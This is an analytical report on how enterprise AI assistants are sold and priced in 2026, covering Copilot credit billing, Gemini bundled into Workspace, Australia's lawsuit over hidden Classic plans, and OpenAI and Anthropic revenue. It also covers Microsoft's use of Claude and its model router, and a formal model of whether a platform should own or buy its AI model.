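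The surveys may not be representative, because employers that offer three assistants are unusual and their staff may be keener on AI than most. Respondents were also asked for their main assistant, which hides useful secondary ones. A worker who writes in ChatGPT all day and uses Copilot to summarise every meeting would count only as a ChatGPT user, although the employer might have good reason to pay for both.

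Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report by The Information that customers in the summer of 2025 found Copilot buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft then began paying for Anthropic's models as well, and gave Copilot an "agent mode" that works longer on a task. The phone company AT&T now has about 18,000 Copilot seats and uses them for most of its automation of individual office work.

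The rise in daily users fits the view that Copilot sold slowly because it wasn't good enough, and sold faster once it improved. Lower effective prices could also explain some of the growth in seats, since E7 went on sale while seats were growing. They explain the growth in daily use less well, because someone who already has a licence pays nothing extra to open Copilot and has no reason to use it if it isn't useful.

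### Charging for each task

Copilot Cowork and some of the tools for building agents always cost extra, even with the $30 Copilot licence. Cowork is an agent that can prepare for a client meeting by collecting figures, making slides and emailing colleagues. Microsoft charges in credits, which cost 1 cent each. The number of credits a task uses depends on the model, how long the task runs, how much information it needs and what actions it takes.

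| Size of task | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Write a weekly status update from a few sources | Up to $3 |
| Medium | Prepare a briefing, spreadsheet and slides for a meeting | Up to $7 |
| Heavy | Analyse months of product data and write reports | More than $7 |

The licence still covers everyday requests, such as summarising a document or turning a transcript into bullet points. Microsoft limits these requests but says most people never reach the limits. Those who do can let Copilot choose the model at no extra charge, or pay with credits to keep using the one they prefer.

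Billing Cowork by usage, separately from the Copilot licence, prevents a few heavy users from costing Microsoft far more than they pay. It also removes much of Copilot's price advantage for the work where agents are most useful. A worker who gives Cowork one $3 task each working day adds about $63 to the monthly bill, twice the price of the licence. An employer paying that much has good reason to compare Cowork with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

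Microsoft has been cautious about introducing these charges to small firms. It planned to switch on usage-based billing by default on 2 November 2026 for new Copilot Business licences bought through resellers, then delayed the change to 1 December. On 4 November, after complaints from resellers, it delayed the change again, to between January and March 2027 (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). For now, a small firm has to set up the billing before its staff can run up charges.

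When the change takes effect, buying a licence will also create an account for these charges with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, if the customer doesn't already have one. The default limit will be 4,000 credits, or $40, per user a month. In *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, Millward (2026) reports what Microsoft thinks a worker could have Cowork do for that amount: prepare for a client meeting, sort an inbox and review sales risks once a week, plus answer two requests for proposals and make a pitch deck during the month. That is 15 tasks a month, at an average of about $2.70 each.

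A firm with 100 users on the standard Copilot Business plan pays $2,100 a month for licences and could pay up to $4,000 more before reaching the default limit. Resellers can lower the limit to zero, which turns the paid features off. But many small firms have nobody who regularly checks such settings, so some will probably pay for agents without having decided to buy them.

Microsoft is also making the paid features easier to find. Copilot may now suggest moving a complex request from Chat, which the licence covers, to Cowork, which it doesn't (Spataro, 2026, in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). If the worker agrees, the employer pays for the use of Cowork. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026), workers with a Copilot licence are due to see Cowork and two other paid agents in the program from the end of January 2027, and administrators can decide how to handle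 requests for access. Rival agents don't get the same free publicity inside the customer's office software.

It is unclear how readily customers will accept this kind of billing. In March, Microsoft's Jared Spataro told Fortune that "customers want per user right now". The number of customers using credits grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September, but Microsoft didn't give the starting number. Millward reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office workers to adopt usage-based billing more slowly than programmers did. Office workers can't test a set of slides the way programmers test code, so they can't as easily judge whether an agent's work was worth $7.

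### Gemini in every Workspace plan

Google also began by selling its assistant as an add-on. In early 2024 it charged $20 per user a month for Gemini Business on top of a Workspace plan. In January 2025 it stopped selling the add-on, included Gemini in its Business and Enterprise plans, and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user a month. Firms that had been paying $32 for that plan and the add-on saved $18, while firms without the add-on paid $2 more.

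An administrator can switch off many of the Gemini features but doesn't get the $2 back. A Workspace customer considering Claude therefore saves nothing by giving up Gemini. Microsoft's customers can still save at least $9.50 or $12 by leaving out Copilot, even in the heavily discounted bundles.

Google could afford to include Gemini in its office suite partly because it makes its own models and had far fewer paying office customers than Microsoft. Giving the full Copilot to 450 million people would cost Microsoft an enormous amount in computing, and it would lose revenue from customers willing to pay for Copilot as an add-on. Microsoft instead includes only the basic chat version in most of its business licences.

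An included assistant doesn't appear to be a strong reason to choose an office suite. The public figures show no large shift of customers from Microsoft to Google after Google began including one in 2025. Paid seats for Microsoft's suite grew by about 9 per cent in the year to early 2024, 7 per cent in the year to early 2025 and 6 per cent in the following year. Growth was already slowing before Google's change, and it slowed no faster afterwards.

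These figures are too broad to rule out a smaller effect. Google doesn't publish Workspace's revenue or seat count, and many Microsoft customers were partway through multi-year contracts in 2025. Google could also have gained mostly among new firms that had never used Microsoft's suite. But Microsoft's customers have not left in large numbers for an assistant that costs $2 instead of $20, which suggests that few organisations choose an office suite for its AI.

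The number of people using Gemini in Workspace is also weak evidence of demand, since they all received it automatically. A better measure would be how many Workspace customers also pay for ChatGPT or Claude. If few do, Gemini is probably good enough for most of them, or at least good enough to make a second subscription hard to justify.

### The Australian case over home subscriptions

Microsoft used Google's approach for its home customers, which led to a lawsuit in Australia. It added Copilot to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 on 31 October 2024 and raised their prices. The annual price of Personal rose 45 per cent, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of Family rose 29 per cent, from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers paid the new price at their next renewal.

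Microsoft also offered "Classic" plans without Copilot, which kept the old features and price. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court, alleging that it had hidden this option from about 2.7 million customers. In two emails and a blog post, Microsoft told subscribers about the higher price and said they could cancel, but didn't mention the Classic plans. Subscribers could find the cheaper plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" in their account, which led to a page offering it.

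The ACCC alleged that Microsoft did this deliberately to keep more people on the expensive plans. It argued that many customers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it, since people rely on Word and Excel and would not lightly start cancelling their subscriptions. In November 2025, Microsoft apologised to subscribers, said it should have been clearer, and offered refunds to those who moved to Classic.

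The ACCC asked the court to order Microsoft to pay penalties and compensate customers. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30 per cent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover during the breach. If all 2.7 million customers had renewed at the higher price for one year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, depending on how many had each plan. Microsoft's benefit from the alleged conduct would be smaller, because some customers would have chosen Copilot anyway.

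The case covers only home plans, and a company's purchasing staff are more likely than a household to notice a missing option. But it shows why subscription figures can overstate demand for an included assistant. A subscriber who renewed at A$159 may have wanted Copilot, or just to keep Word. The number of people who moved to Classic after Microsoft's apology would be a much better guide to how many thought Copilot was worth another A$50 a year.

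## ChatGPT and Claude sold directly to businesses

An employer that buys ChatGPT or Claude usually pays for it on top of an office suite that already includes an AI assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic still have business sales several times larger than Copilot's. Much of that money comes from programming, though, and there is little sign that customers are giving up their office suites.

### Working on Word and Excel files from outside

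OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business to smaller companies for about $20 per user a month, and ChatGPT Enterprise to large ones at negotiated prices. Administrators control the accounts on both plans, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on these customers' data by default. Staff can upload files and, if the administrator allows it, connect ChatGPT to email and shared documents.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, as a preview in January 2026. (Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a separate product built on Anthropic's technology.) Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing describes an agent that reads files, moves between programs and completes tasks with many steps. A user gives Cowork access to a folder and describes the result they want. For example, it might read 40 supplier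 invoices, enter the amounts in a new spreadsheet with formulas for the totals, and write a summary in Word. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude app, so a conversation can now turn into a task like this.

A modern Word or Excel file is a compressed package of text files with a publicly documented structure. Cowork can write a short program that opens the package, changes cells or paragraphs and saves it, without running Word or Excel. Cowork can also operate programs on the screen by clicking and typing. Anthropic also makes an add-in that puts Claude in a panel inside Excel.

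Whichever method the agent uses, it produces an ordinary Office file that a colleague or client can open. Cowork is easy to add because the buyer has nothing to convert. But the company still needs a program in which people can check the file, because an agent can damage a complicated layout or overwrite the wrong file. It also needs a service to run its email and calendars.

### From personal accounts to company contracts

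Workers were using ChatGPT before their employers paid for it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it said that people at more than 80 per cent of America's 500 largest companies had registered accounts with their work email addresses. Some employers were alarmed, and Samsung had banned such tools that spring after staff pasted internal source code into ChatGPT.

An employer can't see what staff type into personal accounts, or close those accounts when staff leave. Blocking the website may only push people to use it on their phones. A company plan gives the employer this control, and it carries less risk than most new software because many of the staff already use the product. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) calls consumer adoption a "powerful flywheel" that brings AI into workplaces faster.

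OpenAI has a commercial interest in that account, and nobody has published a count of how many contracts began this way. The account does fit what happened at Amgen, where staff who had been given Copilot moved to ChatGPT. But Slack also spread from small groups of enthusiasts to whole companies, and that didn't protect it from Teams.

### Revenue, customers and seats

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives OpenAI's total revenue, and 孙 (2026) reports its split between businesses and consumers in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. Anthropic's results come from its filings, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and by EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*. Anthropic's business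 share is an older estimate from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Share of revenue from businesses | About half | Roughly 80% |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of September) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

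OpenAI's business revenue doubled during the quarter while its consumer revenue rose 20 per cent. Those rates imply that business revenue grew from about $2.5 billion to about $5 billion.

The two totals aren't directly comparable. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer spends $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 and OpenAI's records $80. So Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks, though the difference in method probably doesn't explain all of it.

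It is much harder to tell how much of this revenue comes from office work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited the growth to coding, cybersecurity products and the company's Dots agents, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT in February 2026, a month after Microsoft reported 15 million Copilot seats. Both numbers have probably risen a lot since.

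Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each pay it more than $100,000 a year. Its filing also says that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. A million people spending that much would bring in less than $900 million a year, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Anthropic would need tens of millions of such users for its revenue from office work to rival revenue from the rest of its business.

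The developers can grow this quickly without taking money from office suites because businesses are buying much more AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion this year, more than four times the 2025 figure. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its total covers far more than assistants for office staff.

### What company payments show

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment services to businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay for AI. The index shows Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in April 2026. The September figure below comes from Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*. The other figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

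| Month in 2026 | Paid for any AI | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| August | – | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 55.9% | – | – |

The shares for April and August probably aren't comparable. OpenAI's share appears to rise by more than seven points between them, but it rose by only 0.09 points in August and fell by 0.1 points in the month covered by Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. A change in Ramp's sample or method is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in customers.

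The sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, but they are all American and all chose to use Ramp, so they may be more open to new software than most. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, refers to more than half of "all businesses" but appears to use the same data. A firm also counts as an adopter in any month when it pays anything for AI, whether for one seat or 5,000. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Benaich, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

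Ramp's index is good evidence that many firms will pay an outside AI developer, but weak evidence of whether they prefer its product to the assistant in their Microsoft or Google suite. Gemini comes with Workspace, so no separate AI payment appears when a company pays for Workspace. That may be why Google's share was only 4.5 per cent in January.

AI spending is extremely uneven across firms. In July the top 1 per cent spent $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times as much as the typical firm, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). Ramp's figures are monthly, so the typical firm spent about $12 per employee that month, too little to buy everyone a $20 seat. Ramp later revised the top group's July figure to about $8,000 and reported a fall to $7,205 in August. Total AI spending was still growing in October, but by only 1.65 per cent from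 the month before (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

### Inside companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how firms use an outside assistant. The researchers analysed OpenAI's records of organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. They used an automated system to sort messages by type of task, grouped workers by job title, and matched some customers to the accounts of American public companies.

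The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew fourfold among firms that already had the product in June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers. Most of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed little.

The median public company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million at other public companies. Companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were about ten percentage points more likely to adopt it than the rest. Buyers had also tended to invest more in research and in running their organisations, which may have helped them find uses for AI. Among buyers, bigger companies used ChatGPT less per employee.

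Large companies are therefore willing to put an outside AI developer through security review and sign a second contract. With coding tools, by contrast, small firms adopted the newcomers first and large ones more often stayed with Copilot. But ChatGPT Enterprise is designed for large organisations, and the comparison left out public companies that had bought only OpenAI's other products, such as ChatGPT Business. The study can't show whether small firms are slower to buy ChatGPT.

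To see how use spreads within a firm, the researchers looked at 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted the product. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up only 11 per cent of weekly users, executives 9 per cent, and finance and marketing staff about 5 per cent each. Trainees and others early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers sent fewer than average.

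More than half of users wrote or edited documents with ChatGPT in a given week, and many drafted messages, did research or analysed data. People have long done these jobs in Word, Outlook and Excel. But the records end with ChatGPT's reply, so they don't show whether the worker then pasted it into Word or how much editing it needed.

The records also leave out personal accounts, other companies' AI products and tools that firms built themselves. Job titles were missing for many users, and the researchers didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they couldn't calculate what share of accountants or managers used ChatGPT. They also didn't compare ChatGPT with Copilot. All five researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and only OpenAI holds the underlying data.

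### How good the work is

In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges problems that could deter businesses. According to Rijo, they include confident but wrong answers, changing usage limits, and the withdrawal of older models that customers have built their work around.

Even rare confident mistakes make an agent less valuable, because someone who knows the subject has to check its work. If an agent saves an analyst two hours on a report but the report takes 90 minutes to check, the employer gains only half an hour.

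Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list doesn't show how often these mistakes happen in ordinary office work, or whether ChatGPT makes fewer than Claude. An employer choosing between the two would need to test both on its own tasks.

### The fall in software shares

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins for its agent Cowork. The plugins give Cowork instructions and connectors for particular kinds of job, and one of them reviewed contracts. On 3 February, shares in software and information companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16 per cent, and a Goldman Sachs basket of American software companies lost 6 per cent. Press reports put the day's losses at around $285 billion.

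Most business software is priced by the seat, and investors feared that companies using agents to do the same work with fewer people would buy fewer seats. They also feared that some companies might use AI to write their own software, and that others might keep their existing programs but use them through Claude, which would make the programs easier to replace and harder to sell at a high price.

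A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall before any customer leaves. If investors come to believe there is a 12 per cent chance that a software company will lose half its future profits, its shares should fall by about 6 per cent, even if investors still think the company will most likely lose nothing.

The effect of one product is also hard to isolate. Microsoft's shares had dropped about 10 per cent on 29 January, the day before the plugins appeared, after it published quarterly results that worried investors. The economist Marco Taboga met the same problem in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how markets reacted to two Chinese AI models. He warns that the choice of days is somewhat arbitrary and that other news fell in the same period, and he treats the price changes as descriptive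 rather than as measures of a causal effect.

The February fall in share prices is good evidence that investors had begun to take agents seriously as a threat to software companies. It is weak evidence about office suites in particular, since several of the companies whose shares fell furthest sell legal and business information.

### Whether companies are cancelling office suites

Three London boroughs moved from Microsoft to Google Workspace, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been moving about 30,000 public employees from Microsoft to LibreOffice. These moves replace one office suite with another, mainly to save money or to depend less on a single supplier, so they don't show that AI developers are displacing office suites. Evidence of that would be customers letting their Microsoft or Google agreements end and doing the work in ChatGPT or Claude.

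Microsoft's accounts also show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. Revenue from Microsoft 365's commercial cloud products rose 17 per cent year on year in the quarter to September 2026. That was eight months after Cowork's launch and in the same quarter that OpenAI's business revenue doubled.

But revenue can grow while customers leave if those who stay pay more. Microsoft could have lost 3 per cent of its seats and still reported 17 per cent growth if the remaining customers paid 21 per cent more per seat. Paid seats were growing by about 6 per cent a year in January. If that rate continued, revenue per seat rose by about 10 per cent. Copilot sales and higher list prices could explain much of that rise.

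Contracts also delay the evidence, because a three-year agreement signed in December 2025, a month before Cowork appeared, does not come up for renewal until December 2028. A drop in seats, or large customers moving to cheaper licences at renewal, would be an earlier and clearer warning than falling revenue.

Agents could also reduce the number of seats by replacing the people who use them. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Agents working without people could continue through the weekend, so the drop suggests that a person still directs most AI at work. That person usually needs email and software for opening documents.

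### Switching between AI developers

Customers can currently move between OpenAI and Anthropic fairly easily, and many use both. In Ramp's index for August, the shares of businesses paying each company added up to 83.6 per cent, although only 55.9 per cent of businesses paid for any AI even in September. At least 27 per cent of businesses must therefore have paid both companies, about half of those buying AI.

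Customers also seem to respond quickly to model quality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic still grew by about 45 per cent in those three months, but the slowdown suggests that it can't rely on customers to stay through a run of weaker models.

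Price gives businesses another reason to switch. Ramp found that the average price of AI use fell 41 per cent between March and the publication of its August figures, and some businesses told it that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff. One technology company's chief executive told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential". For now, most of the switching seems to be to cheaper models from the same developers. Only 6.4 per cent of Ramp's AI customers used services that offer open-source models.

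PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, takes the opposite view. It expects a lead on benchmarks to last only six to twelve months. But it argues that customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, and can't remove it just by choosing another model. This is plausible for programming. Morningstar's analyst called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", meaning customers keep buying but may not be under contract to do so.

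Office agents could become harder to replace as companies adapt them. Instructions written in plain English are easy to copy to another product, but connectors need a new security review, and staff have to retest each automated task because a different model may handle it differently. Suppose a company with 1,000 seats has built 200 such tasks, and each takes five hours to move and test at $60 an hour. The work would cost $60,000, so a rival would have to be better or cheaper by $5 per seat a month to make up for it in the first year.

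That is still far less than the cost of replacing an office suite, with its years of email, files and permissions. Taboga argues that AI companies with little besides a model are the most exposed when another good model appears, whereas bundles, distribution and switching costs protect larger companies. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its smaller rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 per cent, while Microsoft's fell by 0.5 per cent. These price changes call for the same caution as the February fall, but they fit the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger businesses than Zhipu or MiniMax, and every task a customer automates with them makes leaving a little harder.

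## Microsoft as a buyer and seller of rival models

Microsoft responded to a better AI model by buying access to it, as Apple did for Siri. It added Anthropic's Claude to Copilot, although it already had OpenAI's models and Anthropic was trying to win over Microsoft's customers.

### Why Microsoft began paying Anthropic

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and at first built all of Copilot on OpenAI's models, which the partnership let it use without an extra fee. In the summer of 2025, while customers were complaining about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna proposed to Satya Nadella that the company pay Anthropic for its models, according to Holmes's article in The Information, *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*.

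"At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna said, as quoted in Parekh's summary of the article. Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the maths in Excel and made better-looking slides. He also thought that relying on one developer, which he called "model monogamy", was dangerous because Microsoft's engineers would design Copilot around how that developer's models behaved.

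The account flatters Lamanna, who now runs Office and may be a candidate to succeed Nadella, but the main events are public. Microsoft added Claude to Office in September 2025. Around the same time, it launched Office Agent, which creates presentations and spreadsheets from written requests, as Holmes reported in *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems*.

Claude's contribution to Copilot's later improvement is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at Microsoft. Nadella put thousands of Copilot developers from separate Windows and Office teams under Lamanna, according to 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese account based on The Information's article. In spring 2026 Lamanna also made Copilot's slower, more thorough agent mode the default, and satisfaction rose noticeably. That mode used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

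Copilot sales sped up at about the same time, though the discounted E7 bundle probably helped. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that less than 4.5 per cent of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot, or about 20 million at most. By July, Copilot had more than 30 million seats.

Microsoft could buy a better model within months, but the improvement came too late for some customers. Staff at National Life Group, an American insurer, found Copilot useless in 2023. It did much better when the company tested it again in spring 2026, but most staff stayed with ChatGPT, the company's chief information officer said.

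### Copilot Cowork

In March 2026, two months after Anthropic previewed Claude Cowork, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork. Kahn reported that it used Claude and the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's product. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Microsoft had therefore bought much of a finished agent, not just the model.

Claude Cowork differed mainly in that it ran on the user's own computer, while Copilot Cowork ran in the customer's part of Microsoft's cloud, with access to email, files and meetings under the customer's existing data protection terms. Microsoft's Jared Spataro said Anthropic had demonstrated the value of such agents, but that "Microsoft is all about commercialization".

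Anthropic was at first the only model supplier for Copilot Cowork, but according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), by June Microsoft planned to let customers also run it on OpenAI's GPT models or on Cowork 1, a Microsoft model. Spataro had said that a new model took the lead at least every 60 days. If that is right, many customers would rather have a product that switches models for them than change suppliers each time.

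### How the router chooses a model

When a worker leaves Copilot in "auto" mode, Microsoft's router selects the model. It uses a language model to assess the request, then selects the cheapest model likely to do the job well enough. A request to shorten an email might go to a small, cheap model, while a request to build a five-year forecast from three spreadsheets might go to Claude. Millward reported that by October 2026, 90 per cent of Copilot queries used auto mode. Microsoft therefore decides how most Copilot work is split between AI developers.

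The router has to predict how good a model's answer will be before the model writes it. If it picks a model that is too weak, the worker may get a poor forecast without knowing that a better model was available. For everyday requests, the customer pays the same whichever model answers, so Microsoft keeps the savings from using a cheaper model and has a reason to accept slightly worse answers. An employer could check whether the answers are worse by sending the same requests to the router and to the best available model.

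The router also makes it easy to move work between suppliers. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's in 2026, Lamanna had agent mode use OpenAI's more often, because Microsoft can run them without paying a fee, though it still pays for the computing. 爱范儿 reports that the router clearly improved gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying a product.

Microsoft also sends some work to its own MAI models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company uses them where they cost less or make it easier to keep data in a required location. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

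### What Microsoft pays and receives

Even with the router, Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. Spread over 30 million seats, $2 billion is about $5.60 per seat a month, or almost a fifth of the $30 list price. The same sum is about 2.5 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, so Anthropic could afford to lose this business.

Microsoft separately buys Claude for its own staff. It had expected to spend $1 billion on this in 2026 but has cut the projection by a third, according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, which cites The Information. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* reported in June that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants to "eliminate" what the company pays Anthropic.

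Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is very different because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and receives far more money from it than it pays. The two companies changed their agreement in April 2026. In the table, the terms come from OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, the size of the stake from The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and the 20 per cent rate from Quartz (2026), which cites an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC.

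| Subject | Terms since April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI |
| Right to use OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No share of revenue |
| Cloud services | OpenAI's products normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure, but OpenAI can sell them through any cloud |

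Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI earned the same amount from all its own customers in that quarter, and could pay Microsoft this much because it spends far more than it earns. A 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue would be only about $2 billion, so most of the rest is probably payment for cloud computing.

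These payments offset part of Microsoft's loss when it loses a customer to OpenAI. If an employer buys a $20 ChatGPT seat instead of Copilot, OpenAI owes Microsoft about $4 of it until the payments reach their cap, and may spend some of the rest on Azure. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, but it has no comparable claim on Anthropic's revenue when it loses a customer to Claude.

### Dividing a $30 seat

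The share of Copilot's revenue that goes to the model's developer depends on how easily Microsoft can replace the model. Suppose customers pay $30 a month per seat and Microsoft spends $4 of that on everything except the model. Two developers can each handle a worker's requests for $6 of computing a month. If their models are equally good, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $6, and Microsoft will keep about $20.

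Now suppose A's model is clearly better, and customers would pay only $18 for the same assistant with B's model. Microsoft would keep $8 if it used B, so it would pay A up to $18 before switching. At $18, A would keep $12 after its costs, which is the difference between what customers would pay for the two versions. The actual price depends on bargaining, since A earns nothing from these seats if Microsoft refuses. If they split the $12 equally, A charges $12 and keeps $6 after its costs.

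A router can reduce A's income even if A's model remains better than B's. Suppose A's advantage matters for only a quarter of the work, and the router sends the rest to B. At the same rates, Microsoft pays A $3 and B $4.50.

| Situation | Microsoft pays for models | A keeps after its costs | Microsoft keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models equally good | $6 | $0 | $20 |
| A better, at the highest price Microsoft would accept | $18 | $12 | $8 |
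| A better, with the gain split equally | $12 | $6 | $14 |
| Same rates, but A gets only a quarter of the work | $7.50 | $1.50 | $18.50 |

A could respond by raising its price, because Microsoft now sends it only the work that B does badly. The increase would succeed as long as no other model could do that work.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI lets it run OpenAI's models until 2032 for the cost of the computing. Anthropic can therefore charge Microsoft a high price only for work that Claude does noticeably better than OpenAI's models.

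### Owning the model instead of buying it

A platform owner could avoid licence fees by merging with an AI developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this choice over two periods. In the first, one developer supplies the only AI model, and a separate company adapts it for a product such as an assistant. In the second, another developer offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the company can switch to it.

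The seller earns a fixed amount each time someone uses the assistant and pays the developer a fee. Adapting the AI model makes the assistant better and increases its use, but each further improvement costs more than the last. If the seller earns $5 per use and pays a fee of $2.50, it gains only $2.50 from each additional use that an improvement brings. A merged company pays no fee, so it gains the full $5 and puts twice as much effort into improvements.

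A software seller's experience with the first AI model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model. Switching becomes cheaper if the first developer has published tools and information that also help with the rival's model. When both developers charge the same fee, the seller stays with the first if *k* × *Q* is at least *η*, where *Q* is how much people used the assistant in the first period, *k* is how much the seller learned from each use, and *η* is how open the first developer was.

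In the main version of the model, a merged company has to use its own AI model in both periods, so it saves the fee but cannot switch. The table applies the formulas to the numbers in Xu and colleagues' illustration, where separate companies would switch to the rival in the second period.

| Arrangement | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | Joint profit of the developer and seller | Benefit to users |
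|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.4 | 103.8 |
| Merged, no learning (*k* = 0) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Merged, some learning (*k* = 0.15) | 6.3 | 12.1 | 45.9 | 92.8 |
| Merged, more learning (*k* = 0.19) | 6.3 | 13.7 | 49.8 | 113.0 |

With these numbers, merging raises the two companies' joint profit when *k* is above about 0.12, but benefits users only when *k* is above about 0.17. Between those values, the companies would profit from a merger that leaves users worse off. More generally, merging raises profit, users' benefit and total welfare if the seller learns enough from using one AI model, and can lower all three if it learns little.

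Before September 2025, Copilot resembled the merged company in that it paid no extra fee and used one developer's models. But Xu and colleagues assume that the rival models are equally capable, whereas Anthropic's were better at some of the work Copilot did badly. With such a quality gap, a company loses more by giving up the freedom to switch. However, much of the benefit of switching in their example comes from openness, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their best models than the example assumes.

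Microsoft's current position is closer to an extension of the model in which the merged company can use the rival for part of its work. In that extension, users are better off than when the merged company can't use the rival at all. Microsoft avoids paying the fee on OpenAI's models and can still buy Claude where Claude is better, though it doesn't own all of either developer.

### A replaceable input or a future competitor

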